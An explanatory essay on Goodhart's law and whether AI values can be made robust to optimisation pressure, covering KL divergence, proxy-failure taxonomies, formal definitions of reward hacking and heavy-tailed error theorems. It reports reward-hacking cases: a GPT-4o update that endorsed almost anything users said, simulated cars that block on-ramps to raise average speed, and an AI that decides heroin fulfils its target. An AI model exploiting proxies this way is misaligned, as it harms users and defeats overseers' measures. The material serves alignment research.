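# Can Values Be Made Robust to Optimisation?

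## What are Goodhart's law and optimisation pressure?

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. A common example is the Soviet nail factory described in *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022). Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and within a few years it was making huge quantities of tiny nails, closer to thumbtacks. When the planners switched to rewarding total weight, the factory made nails so big and heavy that they were more like lumps of steel, and hardly more useful to a carpenter. The story is probably part legend. A Soviet satirical magazine of the 1950s ran a cartoon of a manager showing off one gigantic nail hanging from a crane. The example is still useful for defining some terms.

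The planners wanted usable nails. The true value, V, is the standard that determines how good an outcome is, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy, U, is the score that somebody optimises in place of the true value; here it was the count of nails, and later their weight. The error, X, is the gap between them, so that U = V + X. The optimiser is whatever searches for high-scoring options. Here it was the factory's management, but it can also be a market, natural selection or a computer program. Before the quota, the count was presumably a decent guide to the true value, since a factory that made more nails usually made a larger number of usable ones. The quota gave the management a reason to consider options that no factory had bothered with before, and for some of those X was enormous.

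### From a remark about money to a general law

The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who recounts its history in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets. Each country picked the measure of the money supply that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash would explain some of that, but the worst breakdowns tended to be in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

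Other people took Goodhart's law seriously, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the wording most people now know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Donald Campbell had a similar law about social indicators, which arguably came first. None of the three stated a theorem, and the popular wording is too strong, because plenty of measures still work tolerably well as targets. It also leaves out how hard people are optimising for the measure.

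### Measuring the push

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours high-scoring options over those it would have produced anyway. Measuring it therefore requires a baseline, which is a probability distribution over the options that would turn up without selection.

The simplest way to apply pressure is to draw n options from the baseline and keep the one with the highest score. There is no pressure when n = 1, and the pressure grows with n. AI developers use this "best-of-n" method with reward models, which are neural networks trained on human judgements to predict how people would rate an output. Developers use the reward model's score as the proxy when they train or steer an AI system, because having people carefully check every output would cost too much.

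Another way is to rank everything the baseline could produce, keep the top fraction q, and pick from that fraction at random. Pressure rises as q shrinks. The two methods are similar, because the best of ten draws comes from the top tenth about 65 per cent of the time.

To put both on one scale, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each option, take the logarithm of its probability after optimisation divided by its probability before, and average the result over the optimised distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) treats this quantity as the amount of optimisation done. If the process picks only from some subset of options, in their baseline proportions, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's baseline probability,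 so selecting the top fraction q costs −log q. For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

An option's rank u is the share of baseline options that score no higher, so the rank of a single draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the winner's rank is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

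| n | Best of n draws (nats) | Random pick from the top 1/n (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 11.00 |

Increasing the number of samples a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000, adds only about four and a half nats. Best-of-n therefore optimises gently, and applying a lot of pressure with it takes a very large number of samples. By comparison, OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarisation it could usually reach around 10 nats with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system step by step towards higher-scoring outputs, before the true objective began to fall.

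The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that in general the formula is only an upper bound, although much of the literature had used it as an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the better output's probability, from one half to one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. At n = 1,000, the formula would give 5.91 nats. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to contain a repeat. Long texts often meet that condition, unlike many one-word answers.

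In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n does for the same gain in score, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. A system can move far from its baseline in ways unrelated to the score, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour. KL divergence is therefore useful for tracking optimisation within one method, but a given value, such as ten nats, does not correspond to a fixed amount of danger.

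### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Why a proxy diverges from its goal depends on more than optimisation pressure. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguished four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed them further. Regressional failure depends on chance error, extremal failure on entering a new regime, causal failure on intervention, and adversarial failure on another agent's aims. Garrabrant illustrates all four with basketball, using height as a proxy for ability, except in the causal example, where ability is the proxy and height is the goal.

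Height really does help a player, but a random seven-footer would probably be worse than the best player at six foot three. This is regressional failure: whoever selects for a high U selects partly for V and partly for a lucky X. If V and X are independent and both follow the normal bell curve, the split is exact. Among options with score u,

average V = E[V] + (u − E[U]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

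where E stands for the overall average and Var for the variance, a measure of spread. If V and X vary equally, an option that scores four points above average is really worth two points above average. The score flatters, but a higher score still means a better option on average. That is why Garrabrant calls this mechanism the most benign of the four, as well as the hardest to avoid, and advises taking the top-scoring option anyway.

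The advice works only if errors are of similar size across the options. *Goodhart's Curse*, the Arbital essay in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined that term, gives an example where they differ. Five actions are each worth $10, and estimates of their worth have a typical error of $2. Another five each lose $20, and their estimates have a typical error of $100. Every estimate is right on average, yet whoever takes the action with the highest estimate will pick one of the losing five about nine times in ten, because their larger errors usually produce the highest estimate. Adding more options makes this worse. Even without malice, a search for high U ends up where U exceeds V, because many of the highest scores are there. Even when the errors are alike for every option, the reassuring formula relies on the bell curve, and it can fail if extreme errors are common enough.

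Extremal failure occurs when the link between proxy and goal holds over the ordinary range, but selection pushes beyond that range. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, would have struggled to play at all. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this failure. In one, the proxy was a simplification that fitted the cases people had seen, and the terms they left out become large at extreme values. In the other, different causes take over beyond some threshold, so even a perfect account of the ordinary range would be wrong beyond it.

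Garrabrant's mathematical example shows how the true value can rise and then fall as a proxy is optimised. The proxy U and the true value V are positively correlated normal variables, but only points within some large distance R of the centre are possible. As we draw more points and keep the one with the highest U, V at first rises with U. Once the search reaches the boundary, increasing U further means reducing V, until the selected point is near U = R and V = 0. With a correlation of 0.8, V reaches roughly 0.62R before falling back to zero. Overoptimisation is the stretch in which raising the proxy further lowers the true value, and it occurs here even though the correlation that justified the proxy was real throughout.

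Causal failure is the mistake of someone who notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow. Improving at basketball does not make a person taller, though a scout who picks skilled players out of a crowd does end up with tall people. Garrabrant's test for causal failure is whether the problem disappears when you only pick among existing cases with a high proxy value and do nothing to produce them. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failure does not require ignorance, since a builder may have a correct model of wind speeds and still make it wrong by putting up enough windmills to change the wind.

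The last type is adversarial failure, in which someone with different aims knows which proxy is in use and arranges for what they want to score highly on it. For example, aspiring basketball players may lie about their height. Garrabrant thinks this is the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original observation. This fits Goodhart's own explanation that people governed by a target have an incentive to adjust to it. The nail factory is another example, since its managers wanted the reward. The theory of this type is the least developed, and in a reply to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, Manheim agreed that it was less clear than the others and needed more work.

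In practice the mechanisms mix, and the same symptom can have different causes. Gao and colleagues discuss a reward model that has learned to score long answers higher. Longer answers may have been better in its training data but stop being better past a certain length, which is extremal failure. Alternatively, informative answers may just have happened to be long, in which case padding never helped and the failure is causal. The remedy depends on the cause, because stopping at moderately high scores helps with extremal failure but doesn't make padding informative.

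### Two places where a proxy can enter

So far the proxy has been something people chose. A proxy can also enter when they train an AI system. Wentworth illustrates both cases with a deliberately crude plan in which people label outcomes as good or bad and train a system to bring about the good ones.

The labels are already a proxy, because people sometimes call a bad outcome good. A system that optimises hard for good labels will produce things that look good to the labellers. Wentworth's extreme case is a world built like a Potemkin village, with nothing behind its splendid façade. *Lecture 9*, from Lambert's course on training with human feedback, describes a milder case that has already happened. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model endorsed almost anything users told it. Part of the training signal came from users' thumbs-up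 and thumbs-down ratings, and it had outweighed the main rewards. The offline tests looked good and trial users preferred the new version, although expert testers had said that it felt off.

Even if the labels are perfect, training selects a system only for how it behaves in training, so the system may end up with a goal that merely correlated with good labels there. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who use contraception. Researchers would have to look for this kind of flaw in the system itself or in its behaviour in new circumstances, because studying the specified target would not reveal it.

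A more capable system may still fail to work out what people meant. According to Arbital's essay, a system that treats its current goal as an estimate of some formal target will improve the estimate as it learns. But if the target itself differs from the true value, learning does not close that gap and may remove a safeguard. In the essay's example, a young AI is unsure what human values are, so it takes human protests as evidence. Later it scans a human brain, becomes certain that its target as defined calls for giving people heroin, and no longer has any reason to treat the protests as evidence.

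Yet an imperfect proxy does not always fail. If the proxy and the goal are two correlated normal variables with no boundary, choosing the highest proxy remains the best available strategy at any pressure. Arbital's essay acknowledges that nobody had yet written down convincingly when the curse applies. Since some flawed proxies survive optimisation pressure and others collapse, we should first ask what exactly it would mean for values to survive it. We can then ask the practical question of whether the values that people can write down or teach to a machine can become robust if they are not already.

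## What would it mean for values to be robust to optimisation?

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough for us to test definitions on by hand. Two trains approach a railway junction, and an AI agent controls the switch ahead of each. The people in charge most want both trains to go straight on, which has a true value of 0.9. If only the second train turns, it loses time and the value drops to 0.7. If only the first turns, the value is 0.4, and if both turn, they crash and the value is 0. The agent's proxy matches the true values of the first three outcomes but assigns the crash a value of 1.

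An agent that simply takes the top-scoring option will crash the trains. But "robust" is an incomplete word until someone fixes four things:

- The options searched. If a mechanical lock stops both switches from turning together, the crash is no longer an option, and the proxy is exact on what remains.
- The optimiser, meaning how the search works and where it starts.
- The amount of pressure. A weak search may never find the option that a strong one would settle on.
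- The loss that counts as failure. The people in charge might object to anything short of 0.9, or only to a crash.

"Fragile" is incomplete in the same way. Calling values fragile means that if you change the goal by some amount and let some process act on it, the result is much worse by the original standard. Two people who don't specify the change and the process can argue without realising that one may be picturing a single all-powerful maximiser and the other a society of moderately capable systems that people keep correcting.

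### Pinning down the optimiser

In the definition of Cross and colleagues, an optimiser takes an amount of power k, a target score and a starting probability distribution over states of the world, and it returns a new distribution. It has to meet four conditions:

1. With no power (k = 0), the distribution stays as it was.
2. As k grows, the average target score never falls.
3. As k grows without limit, the chance of beating any score short of the highest attainable one approaches 1.
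4. As k grows without limit, the average score approaches the highest attainable one.

The last two conditions are equivalent when scores are bounded, as they are on the railway, but may not be when scores are unbounded. Without the third condition, for example, an optimiser could put nearly all its probability on worthless states and still raise the average through a tiny chance of ever larger values.

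A standard example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's starting probability p(x) by an exponential of its score and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of x = p(x)·e^(k·U(x)) / (sum of p(y)·e^(k·U(y)) over all states y).

The table gives the average true value on the railway in three cases. In the first, all four states start equally likely. In the second, the proxy is the same, but the crash starts with a probability of only 1 per cent and the other three states share the rest equally. In the third, the states again start equally likely, but a different proxy scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.

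| Power k | Crash scored 1, equal start | Crash scored 1, crash rare at start | Second proxy, equal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.90 |

From an equal start, the true value falls immediately. When the crash is rare, the same proxy does well for a while, and the average climbs to about 0.82 near k = 9 before it collapses. The choice of loss matters here too, because the probability of a crash has already risen from 1 to 6 per cent at that peak. Anyone who cared mainly about crashes would say that the proxy had been failing all along.

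The second proxy is also wrong about one state in four, yet pressure only improves the outcome, because the best state still has the highest score. We therefore can't judge whether a proxy is robust from its error rate alone. The size of the error doesn't settle it either, since a proxy that scored the crash at −100 would be very inaccurate but harmless.

Researchers have proposed several conditions that a robust proxy might meet. They range roughly from strict to loose, but a proxy that meets a stricter condition does not always meet the looser ones.

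### No gain for the proxy at the true value's expense

The strictest condition is that no switch from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to another would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward function, which each score what a policy does, unhackable if they meet this condition and hackable otherwise. The definition does not refer to an optimiser or to optimisation pressure. It covers every possible switch because nobody can predict the path that training will take. Training often settles on policies that are far from optimal, and it can jump suddenly to new behaviour.

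Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 when clean. If its owner asks only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy ignores the kitchen but is still unhackable, because a plan that scores higher on the proxy is never truly worse. If the owner asks only for the attic, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. In this setting, leaving details out is safe as long as together they matter no more than any single detail that stays in.

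Even the first request is safe only if the robot's plans are fixed, with no element of chance. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic scores 0.5 on the proxy, on average, and has an average true value of 1.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its proxy score rises to 1 but its true value falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general situation. If all policies are available, including random ones, a proxy and a true reward function are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function has one direction of steepest improvement. If two reward functions have different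 directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one expected reward and lowers the other. When the available policies fill a region with any volume, that change is possible from at least one of them.

Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because both sets still have volume. With a finite list of policies, however, one can tilt the true reward function until two policies tie, without reversing the order of any others, which gives a different reward function that is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in this second theorem, which also requires that the policies' frequencies do not all lie on a single line.

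The second railway proxy shows how demanding the condition is. It ranks the four outcomes correctly, so it is unhackable as long as the agent can only pick an outcome. Suppose the agent can also choose a lottery with a 70 per cent chance that both trains go straight and a 30 per cent chance that only the first turns. The lottery is worth 0.75 on both the proxy and the true value. Turning only the second train scores 0.8 on the proxy but is truly worth 0.7, so switching to it from the lottery raises the proxy score and lowers the true value by 0.05. Even this small loss makes the proxy hackable, just as a crash would.

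Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict because it is symmetric. Under it, a dishwashing robot's reward function is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. The definition also ignores which of the two goals is being optimised, which matters a great deal in an example from Arbital's essay on Goodhart's curse. Making living people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, whereas maximising smiles might produce tiny molecular smiley faces and no happiness.

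The theorem still matters in practice, because giving an AI system a reward function for one narrow task doesn't guarantee that it will act in line with people's broader values. The narrow reward function is a proxy for those values, and unless the two rank policies identically, some policy will do better at the task and worse by the broader values. The definition doesn't settle whether training would find that policy.

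### A true value that never falls, or never falls far

A less strict condition requires only that the true value never falls as a single optimiser applies more pressure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. This condition rules out only the strong form.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a measurement. They scaled the true reward from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, then optimised a proxy under increasing pressure, either by shrinking a bonus for acting randomly or by making higher-valued actions exponentially more likely. The "drop height" is the gap between the highest true reward reached along the way and the true reward at full pressure. True reward dropped in 19.3 per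 cent of 30,400 data points from small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. That percentage depends on their mix of proxies, which ranged in steps from the true reward function to an unrelated one. Still, many proxies that were hackable in the strict sense caused no drop.

Their explanation resembles Garrabrant's example of a search that reaches a boundary. The boundary here is the surface of a flat-faced solid made up of the frequencies that policies can achieve. The true reward rises at first if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's, but it may fall once the search has to slide along a face. Given an upper limit on the angle between the two reward functions, Karwowski and colleagues can calculate a stopping point before any drop. Stopping there prevented the drop in every experiment, but lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the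 environment.

Drop height can, oddly, indicate less robustness when moderate optimisation would help than when optimisation does harm from the beginning. In the railway example, take the proxy that scores the crash at 1. From an equal start, optimisation does harm immediately, and the drop height is 0.56. If the crash is rare at the start, the drop height is 0.91, because the true value first rises and then has further to fall.

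Neither condition so far distinguishes a trivial loss from a ruinous one. A third approach limits the loss at every level of optimisation pressure. The simplest limit depends on the size of the proxy's error. If the proxy is never more than ε away from the true value, no change that raises the proxy can lower the true value by more than 2ε. For the second railway proxy, the limit is 0.1 rather than 0.2, because its only error is an overestimate of 0.1. A limit of this kind is useless if the error is large anywhere, as it is for the proxy that favours the crash.

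The numerical difference between two reward functions is a poor measure of error. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies, while two reward functions that are both close to zero can be nearly identical numerically and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, therefore remove the differences that cannot affect the ranking, rescale what is left and then measure the distance. They proved that if policy B scores at least as well as policy A on the proxy, switching from A to B reduces the true reward by at most a fixed multiple of the STARC distance. The reduction is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies' true rewards. The limit applies to every such switch, so it holds for any optimiser at any pressure. They also proved a matching lower limit, so a large distance means that some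 such switch would lose a lot of true reward.

This is the most useful of the three guarantees because it bounds how bad things can get. But calculating the distance requires both reward functions. A researcher can therefore use it to test a learning method on known goals, but not to directly certify a proxy for a goal that nobody can write down.

An agent with exactly the right goal can also go wrong if it has a mistaken model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same reasoning to that case. If the available policies have volume, then some pair of policies will come out in the wrong order under any imperfect model, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or one side sees no difference between any of them. The remedy again is to tolerate small losses. A model is "ε-exploitable" if it favours one policy over another by more than ε when in reality the other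 is better by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the model is guaranteed not to be ε-exploitable as long as the agent looks no further ahead than

H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] steps.

Here δ is the model's largest error in the probability of anything that could happen next. Suppose we tolerate a loss of 1, which is the most that a single step can earn. If δ is at most 1 per cent, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting δ to 0.01 per cent extends the horizon only to 101 steps. Small errors compound over long plans, so a model that is accurate enough for short plans may not be accurate enough for long ones.

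### Catastrophe in the limit

Cross and colleagues define failure rather than success. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if, as optimisation power grows without limit, the average true value ends up at or below a level η. This must happen for every starting distribution and for every optimiser that meets their four conditions. The level η can be anything from the lowest attainable true value up to, but not including, the highest. When η is the lowest value, they call the proxy just "catastrophic".

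The original railway proxy is catastrophic in this full sense. The crash is its only top-scoring state, so every optimiser ends up there, even one that starts with a 1 per cent chance of a crash and improves matters for a long time first. The second proxy is not catastrophic, since every optimiser ends up sending both trains straight on. Cross and colleagues then ask how accurate a proxy must be before training is certain to exclude the catastrophic ones.

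The words "every optimiser" matter a lot. Suppose we lower the proxy's score for the crash from 1 to 0.9, the same as its score for both trains going straight. From an equal start, the Boltzmann optimiser ends up crashing the trains half the time. But the definition also permits an optimiser that always breaks the tie in favour of going straight. That optimiser reaches a true value of 0.9, so the proxy is not η-catastrophic for any η.

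So proving that a proxy is catastrophic is very informative, but ruling this out guarantees little, because it shows only that at least one optimiser, from at least one start, does better than η. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strong and that a proxy can fail to meet it and still lead some optimisers to poor outcomes. A safety guarantee would instead require that no permitted optimiser could end up at or below η. Even that would concern only the limit, and the proxy could still do harm before optimisation got there.

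### Staying better than the starting point

The remaining condition is only that optimisation leave things no worse than before. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal under some familiar pattern of behaviour, called the base policy. The paper counts a reward function as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy did, and a proxy is hackable if this happens with any policy that maximises it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and notes that it is less strict than the 2022 definition.

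The correlation requirement excludes rewards that never tracked the goal. Optimising the exact opposite of the true reward, for example, would lead to a terrible outcome, but it would be strange to call that a proxy's failure. In the railway example, the original proxy has a correlation of −0.13 with the true value when all four states are equally likely, so by this definition it isn't a proxy. When the crash has a probability of 1 per cent, the correlation is 0.89, so it counts as a proxy, though a hackable one.

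In one of their tests, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic that consists mostly of human drivers. The true reward is less time spent commuting, and the proxy is average speed, which goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally. The optimised cars blocked the highway's on-ramps, which raised the average speed by letting traffic on the highway move freely, but left the drivers behind the blocking cars waiting indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. In all five of their environments, which also included insulin dosing and a language model, unrestricted optimisation led to a lower true reward than the base policy.

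With the starting value as the threshold, this condition is more demanding than not being η-catastrophic, because every policy that maximises the proxy has to pass. The tied railway proxy, which is not η-catastrophic at any level, fails this condition. But the condition is very lenient in another way, because a proxy passes even if optimising it achieves almost none of the good that optimisation could have done, as long as the result is slightly better than the base policy. The condition is therefore easier to meet when the base policy is bad.

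Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also measure loss against a starting point but allow some decline before they call it a catastrophe. Their starting point, the "contemporary value", is the best that a policy can do on average without any information about the world or what people want. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there. The lower reference point, the "primordial value", is the best average outcome when a highly capable agent, with full knowledge of its environment, maximises a reward function unrelated to what people want. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A catastrophe is an outcome below a chosen threshold between these two levels.

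This is a sensible meaning for the word because it separates disappointing results from destruction, but it assumes that ignorance is fairly harmless. That assumption is reasonable for a robot lying on the floor, or for a power grid whose operators ignore an incompetent coding agent. It is less reasonable for the railway junction, where setting the switches at random crashes the trains a quarter of the time.

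### Robustness to scale

These conditions all test a proxy while much of the surrounding system stays fixed. *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) applies the idea to a whole AI system, which should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when its capability changes. Garrabrant distinguishes three kinds of this robustness.

A system is robust to scaling up if its safety does not depend on its being too weak to cause trouble. Garrabrant suggests imagining what would happen if the AI actually maximised whatever it is optimising for. For instance, if the designers expected it to do a task in a particular way, a more capable version may find a disastrous method they never thought of. If they added restrictions so that the best remaining method had a useful side effect, the more capable version may find a way round the restrictions. In the strongest form of robustness, the goal would be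 formulated so that it survives any amount of optimisation pressure. Wentworth calls such a formulation a "True Name".

A system is not robust to scaling down if it is safe only when it is capable enough. Garrabrant's example is an AI that predicts what people would approve of and acts only on those predictions. It behaves well if its predictions are perfect, but if they are poor, the errors can multiply as it stacks one predicted person on another, until it is in effect pursuing a random goal. The definition of an optimiser above does not cover this failure, because it assumes that more power never lowers the average proxy score and that no power means no change.

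Robustness to relative scale matters when one part of a system checks another. If one component suggests plans and a second looks for flaws in them, improving only the first can produce plans that exploit the second's blind spots. Total optimisation pressure is then a poor guide to safety, because the outcome depends on how capable the two components are relative to each other.

Garrabrant doubted that anyone could easily achieve all this, and accepted that people might have to rely on systems that aren't very robust and avoid pushing them too far. A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* was wary even of systems that look robust, because properties of complex systems that seem independent of scale usually hold only across some orders of magnitude. A useful claim of robustness would therefore include the range of optimisation pressure over which it holds. In the railway example, where the crash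 starts at 1 per cent, the average true value rises only until about k = 9. If the crash were rarer, that range would be longer, but the trains would still crash eventually.

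## When do rare large errors decide the outcome?

The railway has only four outcomes, so we could write down the proxy's error for each. A real search covers too many options for that, so we can usually describe only the distribution of errors, meaning how often they are small and how often they are enormous. The frequency of enormous errors can determine whether strong optimisation works.

As before, U = V + X. Assume for now that the true value V and the error X are independent. Under this strong assumption, which we will drop later, selecting for a high score never gives a worse average outcome than picking at random. To see why, fix the error at some value x. Requiring U > t then means requiring V > t − x, and removing the low values of V cannot lower its average. The same holds for every x, so it holds overall. We have yet to work out how much better than random the result will be.

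### Normal errors are wasteful but not ruinous

Suppose that V and X are both normal, with averages of zero and variances σV² and σX². The basketball example used a formula for the average true value at a given score, and its derivation is short. Look for a number k that makes V − kU uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V with U is σV², because the independent error adds nothing to it, and the variance of U is σV² + σX². The covariance of V − kU with U is therefore σV² − k(σV² + σX²), which is zero when k = σV²/(σV² + σX²). For variables that are jointly normal, as these are, zero correlation implies independence. The average of V − kU is therefore zero at every score, and

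E[V | U = u] = u·σV²/(σV² + σX²).

If true value and error both have variance 1, the top thousandth of options by score have an average true value of 2.4, and the top millionth have 3.5. Selecting directly on true value would give averages of 3.4 and 4.9. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) describe such a proxy as "inefficient" but "not doomed".

The overstatement in a selected option's score is also called the "optimizer's curse". *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a change that makes a system worse by an amount e. The measurement has normal noise with a standard deviation of e, and the tester accepts the change only if it measures as an improvement. Among accepted changes, the average error is about 1.53e, so a loss of e looks on average like a gain of about 0.5e.

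### Why heavy-tailed errors are different

The normal curve falls off very fast. Fewer than 1 per cent of the values more than four standard deviations above the mean are also more than five above it. Suppose the true value V and the error X are both standard normal, and an option scores 6. A true value of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 6. High scores therefore tend to come from a high true value combined with a large error.

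A variable is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(sx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Thomas and Kwa use a density proportional to e^(−√|x|). If V and X both have this density, a score of 100 is roughly 60 times as likely to split into 100 and 0 as into 50 and 50. A top score then comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error. If extreme errors are also sufficiently more common than extreme true values, it nearly always comes from error.

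Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved two theorems about this. Both treat optimisation as discarding every option that scores below a threshold t, and then raising t. Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It assumes that V and X are independent and that:

- V has a finite average.
- X is "subexponential", which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of the error, P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows. In other words, when two errors have an enormous sum, one of them is almost certainly enormous by itself.
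- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches 0 for some p > 1.

Under these conditions, E[V | X + V ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t grows. Extreme selection on the proxy ends up achieving nothing.

This happens because a higher true value barely raises an option's chance of passing. An option with true value v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v. Suppose that the probability of an error greater than x is 1/x³ for large x, and that the threshold is 1,000. An option worth 3 needs an error of at least 997, and an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 1,000. The first is only 0.9 per cent more likely to pass. With standard normal errors and a threshold of 10, the same difference in value would multiply the chance of passing by more than 100 billion. Some options might be good enough to pass without a large error, but the third condition makes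 them too rare to matter.

Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails. If V and X are independent, V has a finite average and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches 0, then E[V | X + V > t] grows without limit. Normal errors and errors with a fixed maximum both meet the ratio condition. The result holds because, for any level c, an option worth less than c needs at least one more unit of error to pass t than an option worth more than c + 1. As t grows, that extra unit becomes so improbable that options worth less than c all but disappear from the selection.

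Thomas and Kwa call the outcome of Theorem 5 "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is unfortunate, because a proxy with this outcome is not catastrophic in the sense Cross and colleagues defined. The average true value only returns to its starting point, and one reader of the post objected that this isn't very bad. The reply was that the phrase echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one, and that the starting point might itself be terrible if a highly capable system is acting at random.

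Exponential errors fall between the two theorems. However large such an error already is, the chance that it is at least one unit larger is the same, so raising the threshold eventually stops changing the average true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out the case where the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. By its formula, the average true value levels off at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, and at 0.58 if the average error is 1, which is only slightly above the 0.5 expected from a random pick.

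Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, extended this analysis to best-of-n selection when the true value has a maximum. As n grows, the true value climbs towards that maximum under normal errors, reaches a plateau under two-sided exponential errors, and eventually returns to the average under heavy-tailed errors. They simulated up to 512 draws at six levels of correlation between proxy and true value. The four heaviest-tailed error distributions produced a downturn at every level, though a higher correlation made it later and smaller.

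Selection can therefore do harm even when the correlation is high. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with heavy-tailed errors, selection can become counterproductive once the fraction kept is smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation before selection. This threshold is nearly half of all options at a correlation of 0.9, and 14 per cent at 0.99. To avoid this when keeping only the top 1 per cent, the correlation would have to be 0.99995. These figures are a rough guide for unfavourable cases. In an example where the true value was also heavy-tailed, the harm began only around the top one in four million.

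### Enormous scores at almost no KL cost

Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the training objective is

average U − β·KL,

where β sets the size of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model's errors stay small near the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence can't guarantee this. If the original model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence below ε.

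The construction starts with a high threshold t. The new policy produces scores above t with a total probability of c/t, for some constant c, and otherwise behaves like the original model. Since those scores are all above t, they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t)·log[(c/t)/P(U > t)].

For a heavy-tailed score, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so this penalty shrinks to zero as t grows, while the gain remains.

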